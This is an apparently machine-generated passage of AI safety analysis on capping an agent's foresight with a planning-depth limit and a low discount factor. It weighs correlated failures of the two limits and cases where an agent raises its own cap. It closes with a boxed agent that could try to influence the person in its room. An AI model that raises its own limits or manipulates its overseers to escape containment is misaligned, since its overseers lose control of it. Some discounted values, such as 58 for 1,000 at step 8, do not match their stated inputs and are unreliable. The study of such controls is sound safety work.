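Suppose an agent has a planning-depth cap of 5, a γ of 0.7 and zero leaf values, and can choose between 1 now and a project that pays R at step 8. If R were 1,000, an agent limited only by the discount factor would value the project at 58 and start it. The cap prevents this. If someone removes the cap, the low γ still makes the agent decline any project that pays less than about 17. A low γ during training also limits how much foresight an evaluator can store, which a cap cannot do.

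If the developer uses the evaluator's leaf values instead of zero, the pair is weaker. An evaluator trained at γ = 0.7 would return the value of 58, and the agent would start the project despite the cap.

A low γ also gives the agent less reason to raise its own cap. In the customer's offer, the payment of 4 at step 3 is worth 1.37 at γ = 0.7, so an agent with both limits would still raise its cap to get it. At γ = 0.5, the payment is worth 0.5, and the agent would not raise its cap.

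Using both limits adds more safety if they fail independently. Suppose each has a 10% chance of failing. If they fail independently, both fail 1% of the time. But if half of each limit's failures come from a single cause that defeats both, they fail together about 5% of the time.

Several things could defeat both the planning-depth cap and the discount factor. A deployer who wants more foresight has a reason to remove both, and a dishonest developer could misreport both. Neither limit prevents harm that takes only two steps, since a reward two steps away is inside the cap and keeps 49% of its weight at γ = 0.7.

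A language model's training text could be a common cause of both lasting long-term dispositions and hidden search. If so, adding a cap to the model would protect against less than one might expect from a cap implemented in separate code.

One advantage of Cohen's boxed agent is that its physical barrier has less in common with a discount factor. The agent's training is meant to make it indifferent to anything after the episode, and the sealed room keeps its actions from affecting the outside world before then. A flaw in the training would not unlock the door, but an agent that did care about later episodes could try to influence the person in the room, who will eventually leave.
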